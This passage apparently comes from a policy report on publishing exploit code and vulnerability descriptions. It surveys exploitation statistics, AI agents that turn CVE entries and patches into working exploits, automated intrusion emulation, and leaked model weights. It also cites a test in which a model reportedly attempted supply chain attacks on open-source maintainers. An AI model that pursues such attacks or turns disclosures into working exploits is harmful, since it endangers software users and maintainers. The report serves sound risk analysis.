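A vulnerability with public attack code was about eight times as likely to be attacked as one without it. Yet four out of five vulnerabilities with public code had no detected attacks, and about two thirds of the attacked vulnerabilities had no public code. Attackers had evidently written or bought exploits for those, or hadn't needed any, since some website flaws can be attacked by typing a line of text into a form.

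Code makes a bigger difference to the volume of attacks. Among vulnerabilities that were attacked, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity and affected six times as many organisations. When the researchers looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, which excludes many simple website flaws, the activity ratio rose to nearly 30.

These ratios are probably too high because of how the sensors work. A sensor detects an attack by its *signature*, a pattern that somebody wrote after seeing the attack or the code. Public code makes a signature easier to write, so attacks with private exploits are more likely to go uncounted. A sensor may also count an attack on software that the target doesn't have, or a test by a company's own security team. But these errors would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 15.

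### Code released before the patch

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) examined 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Relative to the patch date, attacks spread an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. Volume 7, which covered four years of vulnerabilities instead of one, put the difference at 98 days.

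The researchers proposed three explanations to test, because early attacks don't necessarily mean that early code is harmful. Early code might speed up patching by convincing owners and vendors that a flaw was real. It might speed up detection, so that sensors picked up attacks that were happening anyway. Or it might help attackers start sooner.

They rejected the first explanation because organisations took slightly longer to fix a flaw when the code came first, an average of 63 days against 53 when the patch came first. To test the second, they checked whether detections jumped as soon as sensors had a signature, as they should have if attacks had already been under way unseen. Sensors detected a first attack that day for 17% of the vulnerabilities, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all attack activity. Signatures also took longer to appear when the code came out before the patch.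 That left the third explanation, and they concluded that early release helps attackers more than defenders.

Kenna, which sold software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, commissioned the work and supplied most of the data. Cyentia did the analysis. Kenna stood to benefit from evidence that attackers use only a few vulnerabilities and that good data can identify them, but it had no obvious stake in when researchers release exploits. The funding is a smaller concern than the design of the comparison.

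Counting from the patch date creates some of the shift by itself. Suppose researchers announce two flaws on January 1 and criminals attack both on April 1. The first vendor releases a patch on January 1, so the attack comes 90 days after the patch. The second vendor releases one on March 1, after somebody has published an exploit, so the attack comes 31 days after the patch. Early exploit code seems to have brought the attack forward by 59 days, although both attacks happened on the same day. The published averages don't show how much of the 98 days comes from slow patches.

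Early code also tends to appear when something has already gone wrong. A researcher may publish because the vendor is ignoring the flaw, or because attackers are using it and defenders need to see how. In the second case the attacks cause the publication. Volume 6 raised the possibility of such confounding factors and promised to account for them, but Volume 7 wrongly claimed to have "ruled out all other hypotheses" when it had tested only two. I would put more weight on its finding that early code doesn't speed up patching, because that counts against a specific benefit claimed by supporters of early release.

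### A forecast for BlueKeep

A statistical model can hold some of the other differences between vulnerabilities constant. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of EPSS, a model that estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within a year of its publication. The model is based on 25,159 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2018, of which attackers had exploited 921, or 3.7%. It gives each vulnerability points for 16 characteristics, such as the maker of the software and the number of web pages listed in the vulnerability's CVE entry. Two of the 16 are whether a proof of concept has been published and whether there is *weaponised* code, meaning an exploit built into Metasploit or one of two commercial tools.

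The points are *log-odds*, a scale on which zero means an even chance and separate effects can be added. Jacobs and colleagues used BlueKeep as their worked example. Every vulnerability starts at −6.18. BlueKeep gets 2.44 for being in a Microsoft product, 0.57 for allowing code execution, 0.23 for being remote, 2.424 for its ten references, 1.50 for a proof of concept and 2.00 for weaponised code. The total, L, is 2.984, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−L) converts to a probability of 95%.

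Removing terms shows how much of the forecast depends on code:

| BlueKeep with | Log-odds | Predicted chance of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept and weaponised code | 2.984 | 95% |
| Proof of concept only | 0.984 | 73% |
| No public or weaponised code | −0.516 | 37% |
| No code, and one reference instead of ten | −2.24 | 10% |

Even without any attack code, BlueKeep would have been ten times as likely to be exploited as the average vulnerability. In the last row, which involves no code, going from one reference to ten raises the forecast from 10% to 37%. We would expect this if attention hazards were real, but people also write more about flaws that are already dangerous.

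A modest attack made the forecast come true in October. EPSS predicts whether sensors will detect any exploitation, so a coin miner counts as much as another WannaCry. The paper predates the free Metasploit module, so its entry for weaponised code probably refers to Immunity's commercial tool. If so, the 2.00 points cover exploits for sale as well as exploits anyone can download.

The model cannot isolate how much releasing a proof of concept would raise the probability of attack, although Jacobs and colleagues suggested using it to ask that question. In its data, vulnerabilities with public code are attacked more often, partly because researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws. A flaw that gives control of a million Windows machines is worth both an exploit writer's time and a criminal's. If Rapid7 had deleted its BlueKeep module, the flaw would still have attracted criminals,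 and the real probability of attack might have fallen by much less than the table implies. The table gives the right forecast once somebody learns that code exists, but it is only a rough guide to the effect of publishing it.

### What a ransomware gang did with advisories and code

Attackers' own conversations show more directly what they use. In February 2025 somebody leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a ransomware gang, written between September 2023 and September 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the members mentioned 62 vulnerabilities by CVE number, 53 of which attackers are known to have exploited. They often discussed a flaw within days of the vendor's advisory. They mentioned three before the official CVE entries were public, but these mentions aren't evidence of inside knowledge, because VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found that the vendors had already named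 the flaws in advisories.

Zafran, another security company, described two cases that show the difference public attack code can make. The gang began discussing a flaw in the email software Zimbra seven months after its disclosure, then adapted a public proof of concept and was attacking within two days. It built and checked its own exploit for a flaw in PAN-OS, the software on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, within four days of that flaw's disclosure.

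The second case counts against the premise that a written account leaves the hardest part undone, since that part took this gang less than a week for this flaw. Some members were reluctant to use public code, and they argued about whether to pay for private development instead. Still, copying an exploit saved time even for a gang that could write its own, and most criminals have fewer programmers than Black Basta had. The chats cover a single successful group, so they can't show how many others read the same advisories and failed to exploit the flaws.

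### Attacks before anyone publishes

Publication matters less if attacks have already begun. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) said this happens "routinely".

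The average can be −7 days even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7. VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE entry, and its figures are less dramatic. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) listed 884 vulnerabilities with a first known attack in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), while the median time to known exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80.

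Attacks are arriving sooner, but most still follow a public description. One of VulnCheck's counts is evidence against AI-written exploits as the cause, although the timing would fit. The number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If attackers were simply turning each new description into an exploit, the number of attacks within a month of publication should have risen too, but it stayed at roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figure may grow, because evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

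When attackers already know about a flaw, a leak or written account can only add more attackers. This happened with the SharePoint flaws of July 2025, which at least two groups used before the patch and three more used afterwards, according to Help Net Security's report on Mandiant's findings. Some of the worst attackers don't depend on published code. VulnCheck (2026) found that more than half of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks were discovered because someone was exploiting them as zero-days, and that about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

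Public exploit code has become a less reliable sign that a vulnerability will be attacked. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities from 2025. Householder and colleagues found code for 3,164 vulnerabilities in six years, but VulnCheck searches far more places, so the totals aren't comparable. VulnCheck also found that AI-generated code accounted for much of the recent growth, and that some of this code didn't work. Attackers exploited about 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025. A model like the 2019 EPSS, which gives 1.50 points for any proof of concept, would overestimate the risk of an attack when the code doesn't work.

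### The argument over publishing exploits

People who publish exploits say defenders need them. Rapid7 argued that "democratic access to attacker capabilities" matters most to defenders who rely on free tools. A large company can buy a BlueKeep exploit from Immunity, and a criminal may be able to buy or write one, but a hospital's two-person security team probably can't do either. With the free Metasploit module, the team could check that a patch worked and show a reluctant manager what would happen without it.

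Public code also lets defenders find problems that a description might not reveal. Some security products stop an attack by cutting the connection when they recognise malicious code, but cutting the connection during the BlueKeep exploit was likely to crash the machine. Rapid7 therefore urged people to test their products against the module.

Detection is probably the best argument for publishing attack code. Microsoft could recognise the module in early September, weeks before the attack on Beaumont's honeypots, so its customers already had protection when the attackers copied the code. Beardsley told TechTarget that defenders are usually happy when unsophisticated attackers borrow from Metasploit, because the code is well known, and that private techniques are harder to stop. This is a fair point about attackers who would have found another exploit, but it is weaker when the attackers would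 not have had one.

The claim that public attack code forces people to fix vulnerabilities has weaker support. The Kenna studies found no such effect when the code came out before the patch. For BlueKeep, Sophos reported that scans found almost a million vulnerable computers in May and 805,665 on July 2. Many owners were therefore patching before any free exploit existed, though far from all. In September, Rapid7 cited a different scanner's count of just over a million. The counts used different methods, and all were taken before the module could have had any effect.

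Much of the disagreement is about timing. The Kenna studies' strongest evidence is against releasing attack code before a patch, which Rapid7 did not do. Kenna Security found that organisations typically fix half of their vulnerable machines within a month of a patch and 80% within about five months. A researcher who waits three or four months therefore gives most owners time to act, and the remaining defenders can still use the code for testing. Volume 7 praised Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, for adding a 30-day wait between a patch and the release of full details.

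Another compromise is to publish a scanner, which checks for a flaw without exploiting it. Metasploit had a scanner for BlueKeep before it had the exploit. A scanner gives defenders much of what they need and leaves attackers with most of the work, though it can help them find targets. By late July somebody had added a BlueKeep scanner to Watchbog, a botnet that infected Linux machines, presumably to list Windows machines to attack later.

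### Two rules that separate code from description

GitHub and the Chinese government both wrote rules on this in 2021, and they start from opposite assumptions.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had removed a researcher's proof of concept for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server that March. Microsoft had patched the flaws eight days earlier, and attackers were breaking into unpatched servers. Security researchers complained that GitHub hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. In June, GitHub published a new policy that explicitly allows exploit code and malware for research and presumes that people who post them mean well. The policy forbids using the site in direct support of an unlawful attack, such as by delivering malicious files to victims. If attackers are abusing a posted exploit very widely through GitHub itself, the company may restrict that copy, usually by requiring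 a login, or remove it as a last resort. A written description can't deliver anything to a victim's machine, so in practice these limits apply to code.

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on September 1, 2021. Article 9 forbids people to publish or supply programs made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger network security, and it makes no exception for flaws that have a patch. People may publish information about a vulnerability once the vendor has a fix, or earlier if they have assessed the need with the vendor and reported to two ministries. They must publish the fix or other precautions at the same time. They may not exaggerate the danger or give undisclosed details to foreigners other than the vendor. Another article requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days. Duties of this kind later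 led Microsoft to send some partners written descriptions instead of code.

The two rules would treat the BlueKeep material differently. GitHub hosted both Yang's slides and the Metasploit module, and its later policy would allow both. Under Article 9, Yang could probably still have given his talk, because Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier. Officials might have banned the module, depending on whether they accepted that a testing tool isn't made specifically for attacks. The Chinese rule fits the BlueKeep record better, since the known attacks used the module and none is known to have come from the slides. But a ban would have denied small defenders the module, and it would have done little to stop a group like Black Basta, which took four days to write its own exploit from an advisory.

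## Experiments in turning written descriptions into working attacks

The premise that a written account leaves the hardest part of the work undone held up fairly well while people had to do that work. Black Basta's programmers spent four days on the PAN-OS advisory, and there is no record of anyone attacking with an exploit built from the BlueKeep slides. Since 2008, researchers have tested how much of this work a computer can do. Their 2026 results count against the premise when the text describes a software flaw. There is less evidence about accounts of whole intrusions, and it is less alarming.

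### Exploits from patches in 2008

The early work used patches and no language model. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that compares a program with its patched version and tries to find an input that is unsafe in the old version and safe in the new one. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input, so the check reveals much about what that input looks like. The system found such inputs for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of Windows computers just to check for an update. Brumley and colleagues concluded that defenders should treat anyone who has the patch as "armed with an exploit".

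Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called the claims of Brumley and colleagues overstated. They had counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Getting from a crash to control of the machine takes many more steps, and Errata objected that the system automated only one step, and only for certain flaws. The same objection applies to some of the later studies, and those that define an exploit most loosely tend to report the cheapest results.

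### Language models and short descriptions

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether *agents*, language models that can use tools such as a terminal and a web browser, could exploit 15 known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models and two standard scanning tools exploited none. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that were newer than its training data, so it wasn't simply remembering published attacks.

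An average run cost $3.52 and 40% of runs succeeded, so each successful exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would charge $25, for half an hour at $50 an hour. By that estimate, the flaws were easy to exploit, and withholding exploit code never protected anyone for long. BlueKeep was much harder to exploit. The agent could also search the web, so it may have read more than the description.

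A year later, most systems still failed on harder flaws. On *CyberGym* (2025), a set of known flaws mostly in C and C++ programs, the best combination of agent and model succeeded 22% of the time.

In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried a broader sample of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. Their system, CVE-Genie, divided the work among several agents built on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. The agents collected the material linked from the CVE entry, installed the vulnerable software, and wrote an exploit and a test to check it. CVE-Genie succeeded with 428 vulnerabilities, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. Dividing the work mattered, since a single agent with the same tools reproduced none of 15 test cases.

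For comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws by hand, or nearly ten hours per flaw. This comparison makes CVE-Genie look better than it should, because the earlier project dealt with memory flaws in Linux, which made up only a small part of CVE-Genie's sample and gave it particular trouble. CVE-Genie also counted some crashes as exploits, as Brumley and colleagues had.

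### Frontier models in 2026

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, using 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code). The model gets the source code, a short description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has two hours to run code that the system should have blocked and to prove this by fetching a secret, and it gets no credit for only causing a crash.

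In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, exploited 157 of the flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 only 15. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average, but an attacker would have to pay for the failures too. At $34.55 for each of the 898 attempts, a working exploit would cost about $260.

Those scores come from machines with some standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

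Scores have risen quickly since then. By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May. OpenAI may have used a different time limit or set-up, so the real increase could be somewhat smaller.

A second benchmark, ExploitBench, is partly the work of the same David Brumley. It supplies the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8 and leaves V8's main protection on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had taken full control of V8 with 21 of the flaws, while no other model had managed more than two. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score.

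The closest modern equivalent of the 2008 experiment is Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox security patches without the advisories. The model produced crashes for 14 and working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes become public before users receive them, so in one case the model would have had an exploit 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out.

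They then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, giving it Microsoft's advisory and the compiled files for each but no source code. It crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws for about $2,200 in total. With eight of them it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, for $15,700. That is roughly $120 per crash and $2,000 per exploit, so Errata was right that most of the work lies in building the exploit, but a model can now sometimes do that too. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to attract attacks, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those.

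Anthropic, which sells the model, claims more in its summary than its data support. Xiao and colleagues wrote that a lone operator without special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon". In their tests, the model produced no exploit for more than half of the patches, and experts had built the test environment. The Firefox exploits worked against only one component of the browser, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Still, their comparison with the weeks of expert work this used to take seems fair for the flaws that the model did exploit.

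The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out the stages of an attack beyond the exploit. In its simulated company networks, a model must break into one machine after another. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network AISI had built in December. These tests don't start from a published description, so they don't measure how much a description helps an attacker. They are relevant because an attacker who has built an exploit still has to use it to carry out the rest of the attack.

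### What each kind of text contributes

The studies gave their models quite different material:

| What the model received | Study | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE description and web search | Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 13 of 15 | $8.80 per exploit |
| CVE entry and the pages it links to | Ullah and colleagues, o3 and o4-mini | 428 of 841 | $2.77 per flaw |
| Description, source code and a triggering input | Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | About $260 per exploit |
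| Patch without the advisory | Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview on Firefox | 8 of 18 | No figure |
| Patch and advisory | Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview on Windows | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 per exploit |

Comparing the costs doesn't show which inputs are most useful, because the flaws and the definitions of success differ too much from row to row. Ullah and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing CVE-Genie on the same 15 flaws with different information removed. It could reliably reproduce all 15 with full information. It reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory, and 9 with only the CVE description. The difference between 10 and 11 is too small to show whether the patch or the advisory helps more. The nine successes from a short description matter more, though Ullah and colleagues had deliberately chosen easy cases.

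CVE-Genie cost more to run when it had less information. For one flaw that crashes a Python library, the cost was $0.67 with both the patch and the description, and $4.50 over two attempts with the description alone.

It is less clear how much a published proof of concept helped. Ullah and colleagues' figures for the 25 most common types of flaw give a combined success rate of 56% when one was available and 43% when none was. Their totals for the whole sample imply roughly the reverse, 46% with a proof of concept and 56% without. Because these results conflict, the study is weak evidence that published code makes an AI system's job easier.

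A patch can replace much of a written description of a flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* described an exploit that Mythos Preview built in under a day, for under $2,000, starting from a CVE number and a reference to the code change that fixed the flaw. An open-source vendor that publishes a fix without describing the flaw may therefore still give a model most of what it needs to build an exploit.

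### Rebuilding an intrusion from a report

Unlike a CVE entry, which describes a software flaw, an account of a break-in describes what the intruder did after getting in. The break-in may not have involved a flaw if the intruder used a stolen password. Defenders rebuild such attacks to learn whether their own systems would have detected the intruder, a practice called *adversary emulation*. This is the closest experiment to a direct test of what a published incident account reveals to attackers.

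*From Sands to Mansions* (2024) introduced AURORA, an early system for turning written reports into attack sequences. It generated sequences from 250 reports, but people still had to carry out some steps, such as supplying the malicious files. Choi, Lee and colleagues automated more of the process in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (2026), using 11 Korea Internet & Security Agency reports on real intrusions. These reports average 41.5 pages and include file paths and commands, so they are much more detailed than most public incident accounts.

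Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each report into a sequence of about 27 attack steps in just over three minutes, for $0.35. About 70% of the steps ran on the first attempt, and 84% ran after the model saw the errors and tried again. The sequences covered 52% of the techniques in the reports, and about a quarter of the techniques they used weren't in the reports. All 11 sequences reached the original intruder's final goal, such as sending out data or encrypting files, but Choi and colleagues counted a goal as reached when a step of the right kind ran, which is easier than stealing something of value.

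The $0.35 doesn't include the work people did. The researchers set up the servers and shared folders that each scenario needed, and switched off Windows' antivirus software. An operator also gave the model a description of the target network, including its addresses, software and user accounts. A real intruder has to find out these details without being noticed, and an account of an earlier incident can't help much with that because it describes a different victim's network.

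More detailed reports also seem to work better. Choi and colleagues tried their system on ten reports from the AURORA project, whose reports average 5,561 words, compared with about 30,800 for the Korean ones. Only 33% of the steps ran at first, and 65% ran after repairs. The test network also differed, so length and detail may explain only part of the drop.

In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro gave Claude Opus 4 their company's published analysis of an espionage group's malware and asked for something similar. The resulting code resembled the original as far as the analysis had described it, but someone with technical skill still had to finish it before it would work. Robert McArdle, one of the researchers, told Assured Intelligence (2025) that detailed write-ups by his company and others were "effectively a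 specification for what the malware does".

This was one informal trial that didn't measure a success rate, and Trend Micro has a commercial interest in publishing such analyses. Its researchers concluded that publication still helps defenders more than attackers, but the trial didn't measure the benefit to defenders. The trial also used a 2025 model, and the finishing work that needed an expert may no longer need one.

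None of these studies used an account of an AI incident, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The Korean results would be a poor guide to whether a typical summary from an AI developer could be turned into a working attack. They would be closely comparable to an account of the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, only if that account included commands and file paths.

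### How far the gap narrows

An invented example illustrates how these prices affect the difference between publishing a tool and publishing a description. Suppose 1,000 criminals want to exploit a flaw. 600 expect to make $500 from it, 300 expect $5,000 and 100 expect $50,000. A leaked tool costs almost nothing to use, so all 1,000 can profit. If only a description is published, each must first pay for an exploit. Four weeks of expert work at $100 an hour costs $16,000, so only the 100 who expect $50,000 would profit.

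| Cost of turning the description into an exploit | Criminals who can profit | Criminals the tool would enable, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 for an expert | 100 | 10 |
| $2,000 for a model like Mythos Preview | 400 | 2.5 |
| $10 for a future model | 1,000 | 1 |

The middle row is too pessimistic because it assumes the model always succeeds, and Mythos Preview failed on 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. If those 13 still need an expert, a description enables 100 criminals for each of them and 400 for each of the other eight, an average of about 214. The tool would then enable nearly five times as many. So far, only studies that used easy flaws or counted a crash as success have reported costs of a few dollars, so the last row is a forecast for flaws that make a worm possible.

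Faster exploit development also narrows the gap, because it leaves owners less time to install the patch. Mythos Preview took about 12 hours to produce eight Firefox exploits, while Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines.

But a leaked tool often contains more than an exploit. The NSA's tools came with a framework for running them, and DarkSword came with the parts that steal passwords. Someone who builds an exploit from a patch still has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. AISI's tests suggest that models can increasingly do some of that work, though its simulated networks have no active defenders.

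The low prices also apply only to people who can use the models. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI restricts that model to authorised security researchers. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safeguards off. When they turned on OpenAI's standard filters and used ordinary instructions, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

These restrictions may not hold for long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. AISI found smaller gaps in 2026, but warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the latest gains in closed models. Until they do, a criminal without access to the restricted models is still somewhere between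 the first and second rows of the table.

### Whether a capable model needs the description

A model that can turn a description of a flaw into an exploit might also find the flaw without the description, in which case publishing the description adds little risk. In 2024, GPT-4 still depended on descriptions, exploiting 13 flaws with them and only one without. It is much more plausible that current models could find such flaws on their own.

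In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system that searched Linux for flaws that give an ordinary user full control. In one run it found, validated and wrote patches for 948 flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each Windows exploit cost more with Mythos Preview, even when it already had the patch, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because Linux's source code is public and Windows' isn't. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, tested the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for OpenAI's previous model. Neither model solved any in the top category.

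ExploitGym produced similar evidence by accident. GPT-5.5 captured the secret 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Mythos Preview did the same in 69 of 226 cases. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw near the original while studying it. The totals overstate the support for the objection, because in these cases the description had still directed the model to a weak part of the program. Bostrom would call that an attention hazard. In rarer cases the model gave up on the original flaw and searched elsewhere, which is better evidence that it didn't need the text.

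Progress in finding flaws has also been harder to establish than progress in exploiting them. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in exploitation but an unclear practical gain in discovery. OpenAI's later Linux results make the gain in discovery look more substantial. But a search like that finds whatever flaws happen to be there. A criminal who wants to get into a particular company's firewall needs a flaw in that firewall, and a published description identifies one without a search.

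If the objection is right, it weakens the case against publishing descriptions more than the case against publishing tools. Suppose each of the 1,000 criminals could use a model to find and exploit a flaw unaided for $3,000, or to exploit one from a description for $2,000. The same 400 can profit at either price, so publishing the description adds no attackers, while a free tool adds the other 600. But if a description cut the cost to $10 while an unaided search still cost $3,000, it would add those 600 too.

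The harm from a description depends on how much less effort an attack takes with it than without it. Fang and colleagues compared GPT-4's success with and without the description, but the main 2026 results come from tests that either supply information about a flaw or ask the model to find one. ExploitGym could provide a direct comparison, because researchers can withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch separately.

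## Leaked model weights compared with leaked malware

Mirai's source code gave dozens of groups a working botnet within five months, and criminals still use it ten years later. By contrast, three well-known leaks of model weights between 2022 and 2024 led to a lot of hobbyist work but very little documented harm. All three models were weak by 2026 standards, though, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone leaked a current one.

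### Three early leaks

NovelAI sells access to AI that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. In October 2022 it announced that somebody had broken into its GitHub account and other code repositories and taken proprietary software and source code. The stolen files, which included the weights of its image models, soon circulated on the message board 4chan and on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built those models by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights had been public since August, so anyone with a gaming graphics card and the usual free Stable Diffusion software could run them. Hobbyists averaged the leaked weights with those of other Stable Diffusion models, a practice called *merging*, and the resulting anime models spread widely. The clearest victim was NovelAI, which lost control of the product it was selling. Nobody seems to have established whether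 the leak caused any wider harm, such as illegal images, beyond what people were already doing with Stable Diffusion.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion *parameters*, the numbers that make up the weights, and offered them to researchers who applied. A week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, but it kept giving researchers access. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released free software that ran a compressed copy of the smallest model on a MacBook. Three days later researchers at Stanford described how they had spent less than $600 training that model to follow instructions, and others soon did similar training on a single gaming graphics card.

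Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June to warn that the leaked model could be used for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Clear cases of harm from the leaked copies are hard to find. WormGPT, the best-known chatbot sold to criminals that year, was reportedly based on GPT-J, which its developers had released openly in 2021. In July Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor, so the leak had given people access to this kind of model about four and a half months early.

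In the third leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. He suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader consider giving credit, but didn't demand the model's removal. Hobbyists merged it with other models and retrained it for conversation and role-play, and no serious misuse seems to have come to light.

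### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Its first public notice, three days later, reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On November 9, Fireworks published a longer notice saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. *Secrets* here are the passwords and keys that programs use to access other systems.

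The notice also described a second intrusion. On October 24, someone used a compromised cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and "run an unauthorized workload", in the company's words (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Reports differ on which intrusion exposed the models. Claims Journal ties the exposure to the first, while 杨 lists unfinished weights among the combined losses from both.

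An "incomplete" copy could be one saved late in training, which may work nearly as well as the finished model, or one missing some of its layers, which produces nonsense. Either way, no copy seems to have appeared online.

The known damage came from the other stolen material. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) traced three cases. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data. A key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents, and credentials in those records then led to a tampered extension in Cursor's copy of a software marketplace. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of users' chats with its AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) said that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the chats carried no label showing who wrote them.

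Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that works for money. 杨 describes the attack as *LLMjacking*, in which thieves steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. Stolen weights would be less convenient for such a group than a stolen key, because it would have to find machines to run the weights on, while a key gives access to machines already running the model.

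### What it takes to run a stolen model

A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights come to about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A high-end AI processor such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs at least eight of them. Together they hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is working on.

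The memory needed varies a lot with the model. According to Tunguz, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would nearly fill the memory of 20 processors. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. The smallest LLaMA model takes up only 3.5 GB at that compression, which is why it ran on a laptop.

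The processors needed to run a leaked model can be rented. At a hypothetical $3 an hour each, eight would cost $576 a day. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, but many of the people who downloaded Mirai probably couldn't for long. Mirai's operators needed little more than a small server, because their victims' cameras and routers supplied the rest of the hardware.

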